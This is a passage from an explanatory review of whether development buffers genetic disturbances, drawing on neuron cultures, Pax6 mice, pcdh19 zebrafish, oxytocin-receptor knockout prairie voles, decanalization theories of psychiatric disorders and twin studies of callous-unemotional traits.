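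The team first grew cultures from mice without Gria1, a gene for part of a receptor that carries fast signals between neurons. On day 10 these cultures fired less than normal ones, fewer of their signals came in bursts, and the bursts spread across less of the grid. By day 25 most of these differences had gone, though the gene was still missing. The team also gave normal cultures a drug that blocks a second receptor, the NMDA receptor, which neurons use to adjust their connections. The drug stayed in the dish for the rest of the experiment, but its early effects also faded, even in cultures that lacked Gria1 as well. This is surprising because neurons rely heavily on these two receptors to learn and adapt, so one would expect any repair to depend on them too.

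The results for six other genes were mixed:

| Disturbance | Early effect | At three to four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No Gria1 | Large | Mostly gone |
| NMDA receptor blocked | Large | Mostly gone |
| Both together | Large | Mostly gone |
| No Dlg2 | Large | Almost gone |
| No Arhgap32 or no Dlg4 | Small | Small |
| No Dlg3, Gnb1 or Sipa1l1 | Negligible | Negligible |

Charlesworth and colleagues suspect that related genes compensated for the loss of genes whose removal had almost no effect. If so, two kinds of buffering occurred in the dish, one that prevented any visible disturbance and another that removed a disturbance after it had appeared.

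They also silenced some normal cultures with a nerve poison from the first day. When they washed it out after more than three weeks, organised bursts appeared within hours and were more regular than usual. A day later the cultures were firing less than untreated ones. The neurons had evidently formed a working network without prior activity. This suggests that recovery from mutations may not need activity either, but the team didn't silence the mutant cultures to check.

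Their scoring method may overstate recovery. For each feature of the activity, they measured the gap between the confidence intervals of the mutant and normal cultures, and counted overlapping intervals as no difference. A small lasting defect would therefore score zero. More variable recordings in older cultures would also widen the intervals and shrink the score, even if the average defect stayed the same.

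*Developmental disruption and restoration of brain synaptome architecture* (Tomas-Roca, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) looked for recovery in whole brains. The team used mice with only one working copy of Pax6, a gene that controls many others while the brain forms. The mice carried fluorescent tags on PSD95 and SAP102, two proteins on the receiving side of synapses (the junctions between neurons). The team imaged hundreds of billions of synapses in 131 brain areas, at nine ages from one day to eight weeks.

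The mice had a normal number of synapses throughout, but the make-up of those synapses was abnormal at some ages. The mice were almost normal at birth. At one week, 117 of the 131 brain areas had less variety in their synapses than normal. The differences had disappeared by four weeks, came back at five weeks, roughly in adolescence, and had gone again by seven. The synapses that replace their proteins fastest changed the most, so the team suggests that brains recover by replacing the proteins in existing synapses.

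Recovery here means only that two proteins returned to a normal distribution. People with one faulty copy of PAX6 can have missing irises, epilepsy, intellectual disability or autism, and Tomas-Roca and colleagues note that the mice have similar problems. Some effects of the mutation evidently last even when these two proteins recover. The team tested function only in a computer simulation of one part of the hippocampus. The simulated responses to some patterns of input were abnormal at one and five weeks and normal at four and eight.

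Whether development seems to recover from the loss of Dlg2 depends on what researchers measure. Neurons grown in a dish without Dlg2 ended up firing almost normally, but in adult mice without it, the arrangement of synapses across the brain remains abnormal, as it does in mice without Dlg3. Activity may recover while the parts that produce it stay different. If that is common, scans or tissue samples could make a mutation look more harmful than it is. Dish experiments could also make a mutation look less harmful than it is, since a network in a dish has far fewer ways to fail than a mouse.

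The third study, *Canalization of neural dynamics by δ-protocadherins in the developing zebrafish optic tectum* (Biswas, Emond and colleagues, 2026), measured how much neural activity differed between individuals. Protocadherins are proteins on the surface of cells that help neurons recognise and stick to one another. In humans, researchers have linked mutations in the protocadherin gene PCDH19 to epilepsy, autism and schizophrenia. The team showed moving stripes to six-day-old zebrafish larvae and recorded hundreds of neurons in the part of the brain that handles vision. Five patterns of shared activity accounted for about 90% of the variation in the recordings. In normal fish, these patterns were almost as similar between two individuals as between two viewings by the same fish.

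Fish without pcdh19 differed more from the normal average, and from one another, than normal fish did. Each fish still responded in much the same way from one viewing to the next, so the differences came from how their brains had developed and not just from unreliable signals. The mutants' average was close to that of normal fish, so comparing only the averages would have revealed little wrong.

The evidence was weaker for a related gene, pcdh17. Fish without it were not significantly further from the normal average, and they were significantly less alike on only two of the five patterns. There were two kinds of pcdh19 mutant, neither of which made any of the protein. One had a small error near the start of the gene, and the other lacked the DNA needed to start copying the gene into RNA. The second kind was more severely affected, as expected if damaged RNA activates substitute genes. Fish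 with one faulty copy of pcdh19 were about as abnormal as fish with two, so half the normal dose of this gene is not nearly enough.

Biswas and colleagues attribute the extra differences between mutants to chance during the wiring of the brain. They may be right, but laboratory zebrafish are not genetically identical, so some of the differences could come from hidden genetic variants that the mutation exposed. Breeding the mutation into a highly inbred stock would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also studied the fish at only one age, so we don't know whether the fish would have become more alike later.

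None of the three studies tested social behaviour. They support the idea that brains can tolerate some genetic damage, but they don't show whether this extends to caring.

### How to measure canalization

A mutant that differs from normal animals when young but not when old may have corrected an error or may just have developed slowly. Children who learn to walk at ten and fourteen months differ greatly at one year but hardly at all at two, even though the slower child had no error to correct. Delay could explain part of the recovery in the cultured neurons and the Pax6 mice, where development reaches a plateau and slower cells or animals can catch up. The Pax6 study also used different mice at each age, because the team had to remove their brains. It therefore shows that the mutants returned to normal as a group, but not that any individual mouse did.

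To see correction in an individual, researchers need to measure the same individual repeatedly. *A model of developmental canalization* gives a way to analyse such measurements:

$$x_{t+1}-x_t=c_t-\theta_t\,(x_t-\mu_t)+\epsilon_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the individual's measurement at age $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the value it would have at that age without any disturbance, which is the floor of its own valley. The valley floor moves by $c_t as the individual grows, and $\epsilon_t$ stands for new disturbances. The strength of canalization, $\theta_t$, is the fraction of the current error that growth removes before the next measurement. If it is 0, errors accumulate, and if it is 1, they are gone by the next measurement. For example, if a child's skull is 10 mm too long and $\theta_t$ is 0.5, it will be 5 mm too long a year later if there are no new disturbances. Across many children, the variance due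 to such errors falls by $2\theta_t-\theta_t^2$, or 75%.

Nobody can observe $\mu_t$. A child may have a small skull because a disturbance held back growth or because the child is naturally small, and should catch up only in the first case. But researchers can test whether unusually small children grow more than average afterwards. Because some of those children are naturally small, this test usually underestimates $\theta_t$.

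The study applied the method to 500 X-rays of 26 people, taken from birth to early adulthood. Between the ages of two and five, the variance in skull size fell by about half. The estimated strength of canalization was about 0.5 at age two to three and close to zero by six. Early differences between children in the frontal sinuses, air spaces behind the forehead, showed no correction and tended to grow. The proportions of the upper airway, which matter for breathing, became steadily more alike, while the angle of the face, which matters little, became more varied. Buffering therefore differs between features of the same skull, so evidence that the brain is generally robust wouldn't show that caring is robust too.

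Measurement error can look like canalization. If a tired child scores unusually low on a test one year, the next score will probably be closer to average even if the child hasn't changed. In the model, when people don't change at all, the apparent value of $\theta_t$ equals the share of the variance due to error. This share was only 1–2% for the skulls. For a questionnaire on concern for others, it could easily be 30%, and a researcher would then wrongly conclude that development corrects 30% of each deviation every year. To use this method on caring, researchers would have to test each child several times at each age to estimate the error.

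### Schizophrenia and autism as lost buffering

Some researchers use canalization to explain psychiatric disorders. Burrows and Hannan (2013) set out the usual version in *Decanalization mediating gene-environment interactions in schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders*. In this account, selection adapted human development over many generations to the conditions our ancestors lived in. Diet, hygiene, city life and artificial light have since changed those conditions quickly. Outside the ancestral range of conditions, buffering fails, and genetic variants that used to be harmless begin to affect the brain. The human brain may be especially vulnerable because it evolved so recently that selection has had little time to buffer its development.

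Burrows and Hannan cite as evidence the many environmental risks for schizophrenia, including infection during pregnancy, city life, and stress or heavy cannabis use in adolescence. They also describe mice without PLC-β1, an enzyme that relays signals inside neurons. In standard cages these mice behave in ways that resemble some symptoms of schizophrenia. Some of the abnormalities don't appear when the mice grow up in larger, more stimulating surroundings, so the effect of the mutation depends on the environment. But a richer cage might train skills that the mutation had weakened, and not restore any buffer against disturbance. The theory makes predictions about how much the mice differ from one another, and Burrows and Hannan report no measurement of this in either setting.

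For autism, Suliman and colleagues propose a more specific cause, mutations in chromatin regulators. These proteins control how tightly cells pack their DNA, and so which genes a cell can use. Disruptive new mutations in the genes for these proteins are more common in autistic people than in their unaffected siblings or other controls. In yeast, many of the more than 300 genes that help keep outcomes uniform also encode chromatin regulators. The human mutations may therefore do harm by making development less resistant to other disturbances. The same mutation could then lead to autism in one person, another disorder in a second, and nothing noticeable in a third.

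They offer the same explanation for the difference between the sexes. Autism is about four times as common in boys, yet in one study they cite, 31% of autistic girls had a disruptive new mutation, against 16% of autistic boys. If girls' brains are better buffered, it should take a larger disturbance to make a girl autistic. But the 31% is nine girls out of 29, and a higher threshold for girls would produce the same pattern with no difference in buffering, just as a threshold could account for Waddington's flies.

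Without further tests, decanalization can explain any result, because it can attribute illness in someone with a risky mutation to failed buffering, and good health to buffering that held. The theory becomes testable when it predicts how much people or animals will vary, and Suliman and colleagues list several such predictions. Damage to the suspected regulators should make the activity of other genes more variable. It should also make animals differ more from one another, have less symmetrical bodies, and cope worse with additional mutations. The zebrafish study later tested whether mutants differ more from one another, using a different kind of gene, and found that they did.

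Neither paper discusses psychopathy, but the same test could apply to caring. In the earlier example, lost buffering makes people 25% more varied and so raises the share who are severely uncaring from 1.2% to 3.5%. Simple damage that lowered everyone's concern by 0.45 standard deviations would produce the same increase. But lost buffering would also raise the share who are exceptionally caring from 1.2% to 3.5%, while simple damage would cut it to about 0.3%.

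That tenfold difference should be easy to detect in a large sample, but only with a test that can distinguish exceptional concern from ordinary concern. The prediction also assumes that disturbances raise caring as readily as they lower it. If the dose curves behind caring flatten near the top, lost buffering would mostly stretch the lower end of the distribution and be much harder to distinguish from damage.

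## Do animals still care when a key gene is removed?

Researchers have tested how well attachment and parental care survive genetic damage in prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. A bonded vole huddles with its mate, drives off other potential mates and helps raise the pups. Laboratory mice don't form such bonds. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022) estimates that roughly 4% to 9% of mammal species do.

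For decades, the evidence suggested that the voles' bonds depended on oxytocin, a hormone that also drives labour contractions and milk release. Then geneticists bred voles without a working oxytocin receptor, the protein that cells use to detect the hormone, and the animals still paired up and looked after their young.

### Blocking the receptor in adults

The standard measure of a bond between voles is the partner preference test. Researchers house a male and a female together for hours or days. They then tether the partner at one end of a box and a stranger of the partner's sex at the other, and let the tested vole move freely between them for about three hours. A vole that huddles much more with its partner than with the stranger has a partner preference.

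Female voles come to prefer a male after an infusion of oxytocin into the brain, but not if they receive an oxytocin blocker at the same time, according to the review *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* (Johnson, Zweig and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which a blocker put into the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, disrupted partner preference in males even though they spent a prolonged period with the female.

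Other teams used knockdown, which reduces a gene's activity without removing the gene. They injected female voles with viruses that lowered the number of oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, and this also weakened bonding and parental care.

The receptor's effect on bonding seems to depend on timing. Johnson and colleagues gave male voles a drug that activates the receptor. When the males received it before four hours with a female, it helped them form a preference for her. Nine other males received it after the four hours, just before the test, and showed no significant preference, while eight untreated males did. The team suggests that an active receptor signals that a partner is present, which might leave a male with less reason to seek her out. These groups are small, and a significant preference in one but not the other doesn't show that the two differed. Still, the result is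 a reason to doubt that the receptor is a simple switch for attachment.

### Voles born without the receptor

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make knockout voles with no working oxytocin receptor gene. They bred three lines, each with a different mutation, to reduce the risk that an accident in one line would mislead them. To check that the receptor was gone, they applied a radioactive compound that sticks to it, and found essentially no binding in the mutants' brains. Losing the receptor didn't kill many embryos, since when each parent carried one faulty copy of the gene, 82 of 350 pups had two, close to the expected quarter.

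Each tested vole then spent seven days with a normal vole of the opposite sex before the partner preference test. The team used two kinds of apparatus, a straight box and a set of branching chambers.

| Line | Mutation | Knockouts tested | Normal voles tested | Apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxtr1 | One extra DNA letter | 8 males, 8 females | 8 males, 8 females | Straight |
| Oxtr4 | Two small deletions | 21 males, 21 females | 25 males, 19 females | Branched |
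| Oxtr5 | One large deletion | 27 males, 21 females | 27 males, 19 females | Branched |

In every line, males and females without the receptor huddled more with their partner than with the stranger, much as normal voles did. They also tended to attack the stranger more than the partner, except for the eight Oxtr1 males, whose attacks on the two females didn't differ significantly.

The team tested parental care in the Oxtr4 and Oxtr5 lines, with 5 to 10 parents of each sex in each group. Knockout parents spent as much time in the nest and in contact with their pups as normal parents did, and knockout mothers spent as much time nursing as normal mothers. The team never found pups scattered around the cage, which suggests the parents fetched any that strayed.

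Berendzen and Manoli summarise the results of a second group, which had already bred voles without the receptor in 2019. Those voles looked after other parents' pups normally, and their own pups called as much as normal pups when separated from their parents. The adults were slightly more prone to repetitive behaviour and less interested in unfamiliar animals.

### What the missing receptor did cost

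Many of the knockout mothers' pups died. The team weighed every litter in which at least one pup survived to weaning, so the number of litters weighed is a rough measure of how many litters survived. The team weighed 11 of 23 litters from Oxtr4 mothers, compared with all 30 from normal mothers. For Oxtr5 mothers, it weighed 8 of 13, compared with 12 of 13 from normal mothers, which is not a statistically significant difference in groups of this size. The knockout mothers' surviving litters also had fewer pups, and the pups weighed less.

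These losses may have little to do with caring. Oxytocin triggers the release of milk, and the knockout mothers' nipples were less swollen than those of normal mothers, so they may have been attentive but unable to give their pups enough milk. However, Berendzen and colleagues couldn't rule out subtle faults in nursing behaviour. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, also points out that their methods section reports a significant number of deaths among the knockout mothers. Some litters may have died because their mothers did, rather than from poor care.

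Pups raised by Oxtr4 fathers and normal mothers were lighter than pups with two normal parents. Milk is a less likely explanation here because the mothers were normal. The fathers may have given slightly worse care, although the team saw no difference in how they behaved with their pups. Pups of Oxtr1 and Oxtr5 fathers had normal weights, so the Oxtr4 result could also be due to chance or a peculiarity of that line.

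Researchers could separate the effects of a knockout mother's milk from those of her care by letting a normal female feed the pups while the knockout mother did everything else. If the pups then thrived, her care was probably adequate. For now, the mutation seems nearly harmless if judged only by the mothers' behaviour in the nest, but disastrous if judged only by the number of pups weaned.

### A week may be too easy a test

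Normal female prairie voles can form a partner preference in six hours. The females in the 2023 study had seven days, so the test could have missed a large delay in forming one.

Suppose a preference grows towards its maximum as $1-e^{-t/\tau}$, where $t$ is hours together and a larger $\tau$ means slower bonding. Let $\tau$ be 3 hours for normal females and 12 hours for knockouts (invented numbers). After six hours, the normal females have reached 86% of a full preference and the knockouts 39%. After one day, the figures are almost 100% and 86%. After a week, the groups are indistinguishable, even though the knockouts bond four times more slowly.

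Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, looked for such a delay in the Oxtr1 line. In their colony, normal females needed six hours to form a partner preference, and normal males needed five days. Knockouts of both sexes showed no preference after the same periods. But after one day for females and seven days for males, they huddled with their partners as much as normal voles did.

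The evidence of a delay was stronger for females. Females without the gene spent a smaller share of their huddling time with the partner, and a larger share with the stranger, than normal females did. Males showed only a trend in that direction. The time a male needs to form a preference seems to depend heavily on the laboratory, since males in Johnson and colleagues' colony showed one after four hours.

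A later study from the same laboratory, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), contradicts part of this. It found that knockout females of the Oxtr1 line did prefer their partner after six hours. The two studies' results for first meetings also differ. Sharma and colleagues saw no difference between knockout and normal voles in friendliness toward a new partner. Long and colleagues found that knockout females spent less time than normal females sniffing and touching a new male, while knockout males spent more time than normal males doing this with a new female and never struck her.

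The disagreement might arise because Long and colleagues' voles had optical fibres in their brains to record activity in the nucleus accumbens, or because each group had only 8 to 11 animals at the first meeting. In the assessment published with Sharma and colleagues' paper, independent assessors called the evidence solid but said it would benefit from larger samples. The receptor seems likely to speed up bonding in at least some conditions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

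The recordings fit the idea that knockout females can catch up. When these females first sniffed a new male's hindquarters, activity in the nucleus accumbens was lower than in normal females. After they had bonded with him, their response looked normal.

### Friendlier to strangers

Sharma and colleagues also tested how bonded voles treat strangers. They removed the partner for an hour, put an unfamiliar vole of the opposite sex into the home cage, and watched for 20 minutes. Knockouts of both sexes spent more time in friendly contact with the stranger than normal voles did. The team calls this promiscuity, although they measured friendly contact rather than mating.

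So a vole without the receptor can prefer its partner and still be unusually welcoming to strangers. Attachment to a partner and rejection of other voles must therefore depend on at least partly different mechanisms. The 2023 study found fairly normal hostility to strangers, but it measured hostility by counting attacks while the partner was in the same apparatus. The later study also found no clear difference in attacks between bonded voles with and without the receptor.

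Normal voles didn't seem to find the knockouts unattractive. When Sharma and colleagues gave normal voles six hours with a knockout and a normal vole of the opposite sex, they chose each about equally often. (The first version of the paper reported that males preferred normal females, but the team later found that it had mislabelled the animals.)

Friendship between females may show a similar pattern. Black and colleagues reported in *Current Biology* in 2025 that females without the receptor formed friendships slowly and were less selective about them. These bonds don't involve mating, so they are a little closer to ordinary human fellowship than a pair bond is.

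Froemke argues that the 2023 study neither tested nor demonstrated that voles can form social bonds without the receptor. In his view, bonding is complex and poorly defined even in humans, and the partner preference test captures only one or two aspects of it. This seems a fair criticism of the paper's title, but the same test supplied most of the evidence that the receptor was necessary. A test too crude to show that knockouts bond normally is also too crude to show that blockers abolish bonding. Surprisingly, the test gives opposite results depending on how and when the receptor is lost.

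### Four explanations

Berendzen and Manoli apply the term "canalization" to this puzzle. They argue that if pair bonding survives without the receptor, some mechanism must be preserving it, and that this is evidence that attachment is canalized in prairie voles. They discuss four possible mechanisms and add that more than one could be involved.

The drug studies might be misleading because oxytocin drugs can also act on receptors for vasopressin, a closely related hormone, so a "blocker" may disrupt more than the oxytocin system. But the knockdown studies, which lowered the number of oxytocin receptors without a blocker, also disrupted bonding. Side effects of the drugs are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

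An embryo that lacks the receptor may compensate by developing differently and coming to rely on something else, while an adult that suddenly loses it has no time to adjust. Berendzen and Manoli describe a precedent in zebrafish, where knockdown of a blood-vessel gene causes severe defects but knockout causes no obvious ones because other genes become more active.

Vasopressin is the obvious substitute for oxytocin. The genes for the two hormones probably arose from the duplication of a single ancestor, and oxytocin can activate one of the vasopressin receptors, V1a. In male prairie voles, care for pups falls only when drugs block both hormones' signals, as expected if either can compensate for the other. But according to *The Oxytocin–Vasopressin Pathway in the Context of Love and Fear*, blocking either type of receptor was enough to prevent a pair bond. In adults, then, vasopressin seems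 able to replace oxytocin in fathering but not in bonding. If it supports bonding in the knockouts, development must have changed its role.

The evidence for such a change is poor. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin in their knockouts, and no difference in V1a receptors in the few animals they checked. Sharma and colleagues later found fewer neurons producing either hormone in the paraventricular nucleus, one of the brain's main sources of both, and slightly lower V1a gene activity in the nucleus accumbens. The neuron counts come from only three animals per group, and fewer neurons doesn't necessarily mean less hormone where it acts. But if vasopressin had compensated for oxytocin, one would expect increases instead.

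El-Brolosy, Stainier and colleagues discovered a form of compensation that starts when cells destroy a broken gene's messenger RNA. This is also doubtful here, because Oxtr1 knockouts have about as much of the receptor's messenger RNA in the nucleus accumbens as normal voles do. Their cells don't seem to be destroying much of it, at least in that region in adulthood.

Compensation could still come from elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues found 1,014 genes whose activity in the nucleus accumbens differed between knockouts and normal voles, with 370 more active and 644 less active. Some of these changes may help the brain cope and others may be damage, but a list of altered genes can't show which are which. One of the paper's reviewers found it surprising that so many changes accompanied such mild effects on behaviour. Mice with the Dlg2 mutation showed a similar mismatch.

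Normal voles may already have parallel pathways to a pair bond, which work more slowly than oxytocin. The knockouts would then bond by the slower route, without needing any special adjustment. Johnson and colleagues favour something like this, and suggest that oxytocin enhances bonding rather than causing it directly.

This explanation fits the delay that Sharma and colleagues found, and it doesn't require any other hormone to increase. It also fits experiments in which blocking the receptor for only the first few hours delayed a preference. But if the slower route works in normal adults, a vole given a blocker should eventually bond through it. The males who received one throughout a prolonged cohabitation still had a weakened preference. Perhaps they needed more time, or perhaps the blocker also interfered with the slower route by acting on vasopressin receptors.

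Bonding may consist of separate modules controlled by different genes, so that losing one gene damages some and spares others. Berendzen and Manoli suggested this before the finer tests of bonding, which have mostly supported the idea. Knockouts eventually preferred their partners but were too friendly to strangers. Separate modules would explain why the damage is uneven, but not why partner preference survives when the same loss seemed to abolish it in adults.

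Oxytocin acts on many brain regions at once. In mice, oxytocin-carrying fibres reach 29 regions that have the receptor. Oxytocin's main function may be to coordinate these regions. If so, a drug that blocks only some of the receptors may disrupt that coordination, whereas a brain that grew without the receptor would have developed other ways to coordinate them. Suddenly losing part of the signal could therefore do more harm than never having had it.

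This could explain why a partial loss in adulthood does more harm than a total loss from conception. It is also the hardest of the four explanations to test, because some account of coordination would fit almost any result. It does predict that blocking half of an adult's receptors should disrupt bonding more than blocking all of them, which is unusual enough that confirming it would count in the explanation's favour.

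The most useful experiment would be to remove the receptor completely in adult voles, without a drug that might affect other targets. These voles should fail to bond if bonding without the receptor depends on compensation during development, and should bond late if it depends on parallel pathways. *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain* describes a way to raise or lower gene activity in adult voles without cutting their DNA, so it doesn't delete the gene.

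A mixture of parallel pathways and separable modules seems the best guess so far. It explains the slow bonding and the uneven damage without assuming a rise in vasopressin, which nobody has found. But the failure to bond under prolonged blockade is evidence against it, and compensation through some less obvious gene would explain that failure better.

### Is this canalization?

This is canalization in the broad sense, because the voles developed without a gene that affects bonding and their results on the standard test hardly changed. Berendzen and Manoli suggest that canalization of attachment may reflect strong evolutionary pressure to keep it. That is possible, since a prairie vole that can't bond may struggle to raise young. But in Siegal and Bergman's simulated networks, robustness evolved without selection for any particular outcome, so the voles' robustness alone doesn't show that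 selection protected attachment.

The bonding studies mainly compare the average knockout with the average normal vole. They leave out how much individuals differ from one another, which would be more telling. These colonies are well suited to measuring that variation because they are outbred (researchers avoid mating close relatives), so the animals carry many genetic differences whose effects could be hidden. If knockouts varied more than normal voles in how fast they bonded, the receptor might help keep bonding uniform. If not, whatever protects bonding probably doesn't depend on the receptor.

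The knockout voles reached the same result as normal females, but their brains had not corrected the defect the way the cultured neurons did. They were already adults when they took a day to do what normal females do in six hours, and as far as anyone knows, they would be just as slow with their next partner.

### The same gene in mice

Mice tolerate the loss much less well than voles do. Without oxytocin or its receptor, mouse mothers release no milk, and all their pups die within about a day of birth. Mice without the receptor also leave pups scattered around the cage, recognise familiar mice less well, and are more aggressive towards intruders. Vole mothers with the same loss have enough milk to raise some of their pups, and there is no sign that they fail to gather them.

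Berendzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The pathways that control nursing and parenting may have evolved quickly, so that voles have a substitute that mice lack. Or inbreeding may have removed genetic variants that would otherwise have made up for the missing receptor in mice. The mutant mice belonged to inbred strains, whose members are almost genetically identical, while the voles came from an outbred colony.

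The two explanations have different implications for humans. If inbreeding is the cause, laboratory mice make parental care look more fragile than it is, and humans, who are mostly outbred, may be more like the voles. If the species really differ, then even closely related mammals can differ in what protects their care, and it is hard to tell which of them humans resemble. Berendzen and colleagues point out that removing the receptor from outbred mice would help settle this.

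Either way, the mice show that mammals cannot always do without one gene for care. The evidence again depends heavily on what is measured. The pups die from a lack of milk, which is a physical failure, so the scattered pups are better evidence of a failure of care.

### From voles to human concern

Pair bonding and pup care are only part of human caring, and none of these tests measured guilt or distress at another's suffering. A partner preference shows that a vole likes to be near a particular animal, but a person can want a partner nearby without caring much whether the partner is happy. A more direct test would be whether knockout voles respond normally to a companion in distress.

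The voles without the receptor also don't resemble people with a severe caring deficit. If anything, they were too friendly to strangers, and the parents were as attentive as other vole parents.

Even so, the result bears on the argument from rarity. The unbuffered model assumed that losing any one of $n$ genes abolishes caring. Geneticists removed the gene for the oxytocin receptor in voles because much evidence suggested it was such a gene, yet partner preference and pup care survived. If many supposedly essential genes are also replaceable, $n$ is much smaller than a list of important genes would suggest. If nine in ten of the 500 genes in the earlier example were replaceable, $n$ would be 50, and the share of people without caring would fall from about 5% to about 0.5%. We can't estimate the true fraction from one gene in one species.

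Berendzen and colleagues note that a knockout animal, which lacks a gene throughout its body, is a better model of a patient with an inherited mutation than an animal on a drug. If humans are like voles, people born with a damaged gene for attachment may be less affected than drug experiments on adults would suggest. By the same reasoning, someone who loses part of the attachment system in adulthood, through injury or disease, might be worse off than someone who never had it.

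Clinicians have given oxytocin to patients with several psychiatric conditions to try to improve their social lives. Some trials found benefits and others didn't, as might be expected if oxytocin is one of several influences on attachment. But oxytocin enters the brain poorly and acts on vasopressin receptors, so a trial may have failed only because the drug didn't reach the right place.

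## Do genetic differences still reach caring, and does selection remove them?

Prairie voles can lose the gene for the oxytocin receptor and still form pairs, but people differ from one another in many genes at once. Identical twins are considerably more alike in their concern for others than fraternal twins are, so development does not fully buffer human caring against genetic differences.

### What twin studies find

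Identical twins have virtually the same DNA, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people. Researchers compare how alike the two kinds of twins are to divide the differences between people into three parts. Heritability is the part associated with genetic differences. Shared environment is anything else that makes children in one family alike, and non-shared environment is whatever remains.

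*Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* (Viding, Price and colleagues, 2013) analyzed teachers' ratings of callous-unemotional (CU) traits in 2,886 twin pairs at ages 7, 9 and 12. The pairs came from the Twins Early Development Study (TEDS), which follows twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. The correlation between twins was 0.63 for identical pairs and 0.31 for fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives a heritability of 0.64, which leaves no variance for shared environment to explain.

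That figure covers the whole range of children. An earlier TEDS study, which Essi Viding led in 2005, looked only at seven-year-olds with high CU traits. The study measured how far their twins' scores fell back towards the average. Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, give its estimates as 0.67 for heritability (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.87) and 0.06 for shared environment (−0.23 to 0.35). The width of the second interval means the family could matter more than 0.06 suggests. If the high scorers are two standard deviations above the mean, the two estimates imply that their identical twins average 1.46 standard deviations above it and their fraternal twins 0.79.

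Heritability is about the same among the most callous children as across the whole range, which fits Guay and colleagues' finding that psychopathy is a matter of degree. If extreme cases came mostly from new mutations, fraternal twins would be much less similar in callousness than they are, because identical twins would share such a mutation and fraternal twins almost never would.

Estimates from other studies vary more, especially for shared environment. The table adds estimates for the five-year-olds that Tuvblad and colleagues studied in Sweden, the two samples in Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, and the 16-year-olds in Henry, Pingault and colleagues (2015), *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits*.

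| Study | Age | Sample | Raters | Genetic | Shared | Non-shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvblad and colleagues | 5 | 1,189 Swedish children | Teachers | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | 6–11 | 598 American pairs | Mothers | 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | 7 | 6,743 TEDS pairs | Parents | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Viding and colleagues | 7–12 | 2,886 TEDS pairs | Teachers | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 |
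| Henry and colleagues | 16 | 5,092 TEDS pairs | Parents | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Three of the five rows come from the same British twins, so they are not independent evidence. The Swedish result may mean that homes matter more at five than at seven, but the substantial family effect at 16 doesn't fit a steady decline. The difference may also come from who rated the children. A parent who judges both twins leniently makes them look more alike than they are, which inflates the estimate of shared environment. A teacher who can't tell identical twins apart would inflate the heritability estimate instead, and at age seven one teacher rated both twins in 65% of the TEDS pairs.

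These problems could change the estimates considerably, but probably wouldn't reduce them to zero. Genetic differences affect caring, or at least what parents and teachers can see of it.

### Why identical twins differ

Developmental noise would appear in the non-shared part, because identical twins have the same genes and the same home. That part also includes measurement error and the effects of experiences that only one twin had, such as an illness or a cruel friend.

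Measurement error may explain much of the 34% of differences attributed to non-shared environment. The questionnaire that TEDS parents completed when the twins were seven had an internal consistency of 0.56, where 1 means the items agree perfectly. Taken at face value, this attributes 44% of the differences to error, which is more than the entire non-shared share. Some of a parent's errors presumably apply to both twins, however, and so don't count as non-shared. Henry and colleagues instead analysed what the items had in common, which removes errors specific to a single item, and found a non-shared share of only 16%.

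Experience accounts for some of the remainder. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* reports that when parents treated identical twins differently, the twins tended to differ in callous-unemotional traits too. Genes can't explain this, though a parent may be harsher to one twin because that twin is already colder.

Differences between identical twins limit how large the effect of noise can be. If non-shared influences account for 16% of the variance, noise and individual experience together typically move a person about 0.4 standard deviations (the square root of 0.16) from where genes and family would have put them. If they account for 36%, the figure is 0.6, and in both cases the effect of noise alone must be smaller.

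A low ceiling could mean either that development suppresses noise or that there is little noise to suppress. To test for a buffer, researchers would have to find something that weakens it, as the loss of pcdh19 may do in zebrafish, and see whether identical twins affected by it differ more than other identical twins.

### A share, not a size

High heritability shows that buffering is incomplete, but it doesn't measure how strong the buffering is. Write $V_G$, $V_C$ and $V_E$ for the variance that comes from genes, shared environment and everything else. Heritability is

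$$h^2=\frac{V_G}{V_G+V_C+V_E}.$$

Suppose that $V_G$ is 64, $V_E$ is 36 and $V_C$ is zero, which makes heritability 64%. If development halves the effect of every disturbance, $V_G$ falls to 16 and $V_E$ to 9, because variance depends on the square of the effects. People then differ half as much as before, but heritability is still 64%. If development halved only the effects of noise and experience, heritability would rise to 88%, because genes would account for a larger share of the remaining variance.

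Tomlinson and colleagues tested whether the causes of CU traits change with a child's anxiety. Their study is useful here because it estimated the amount of variance from each source as well as its share of the total. In both samples, non-shared influences grew as anxiety rose. In the simpler of their models for the British twins, heritability is about 87% for the least anxious children and 49% for children halfway up the anxiety scale. (These figures come from squaring the model's coefficients.) Heritability falls mainly because non-shared variance is five times as large in the more anxious group, while genetic variance is only about a quarter lower.

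More anxious identical twins are less alike in how callous they seem. Weaker buffering in anxious children could explain this, but so could more varied lives. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that one twin may have suffered more adversity than the other, although they had no measure of trauma. Parents may also judge anxious children less accurately.

The genetic results could help to decide, because a general loss of buffering should also make genetic differences matter more. In the simpler model, genetic differences matter slightly less in anxious children. But in the best-fitting model, which also lets the effect of shared environment vary with anxiety, they matter more. The team suspects that this reversal is an artefact of estimating a very small shared-environment effect. They may be right, but until someone settles it, the result isn't evidence for or against buffering.

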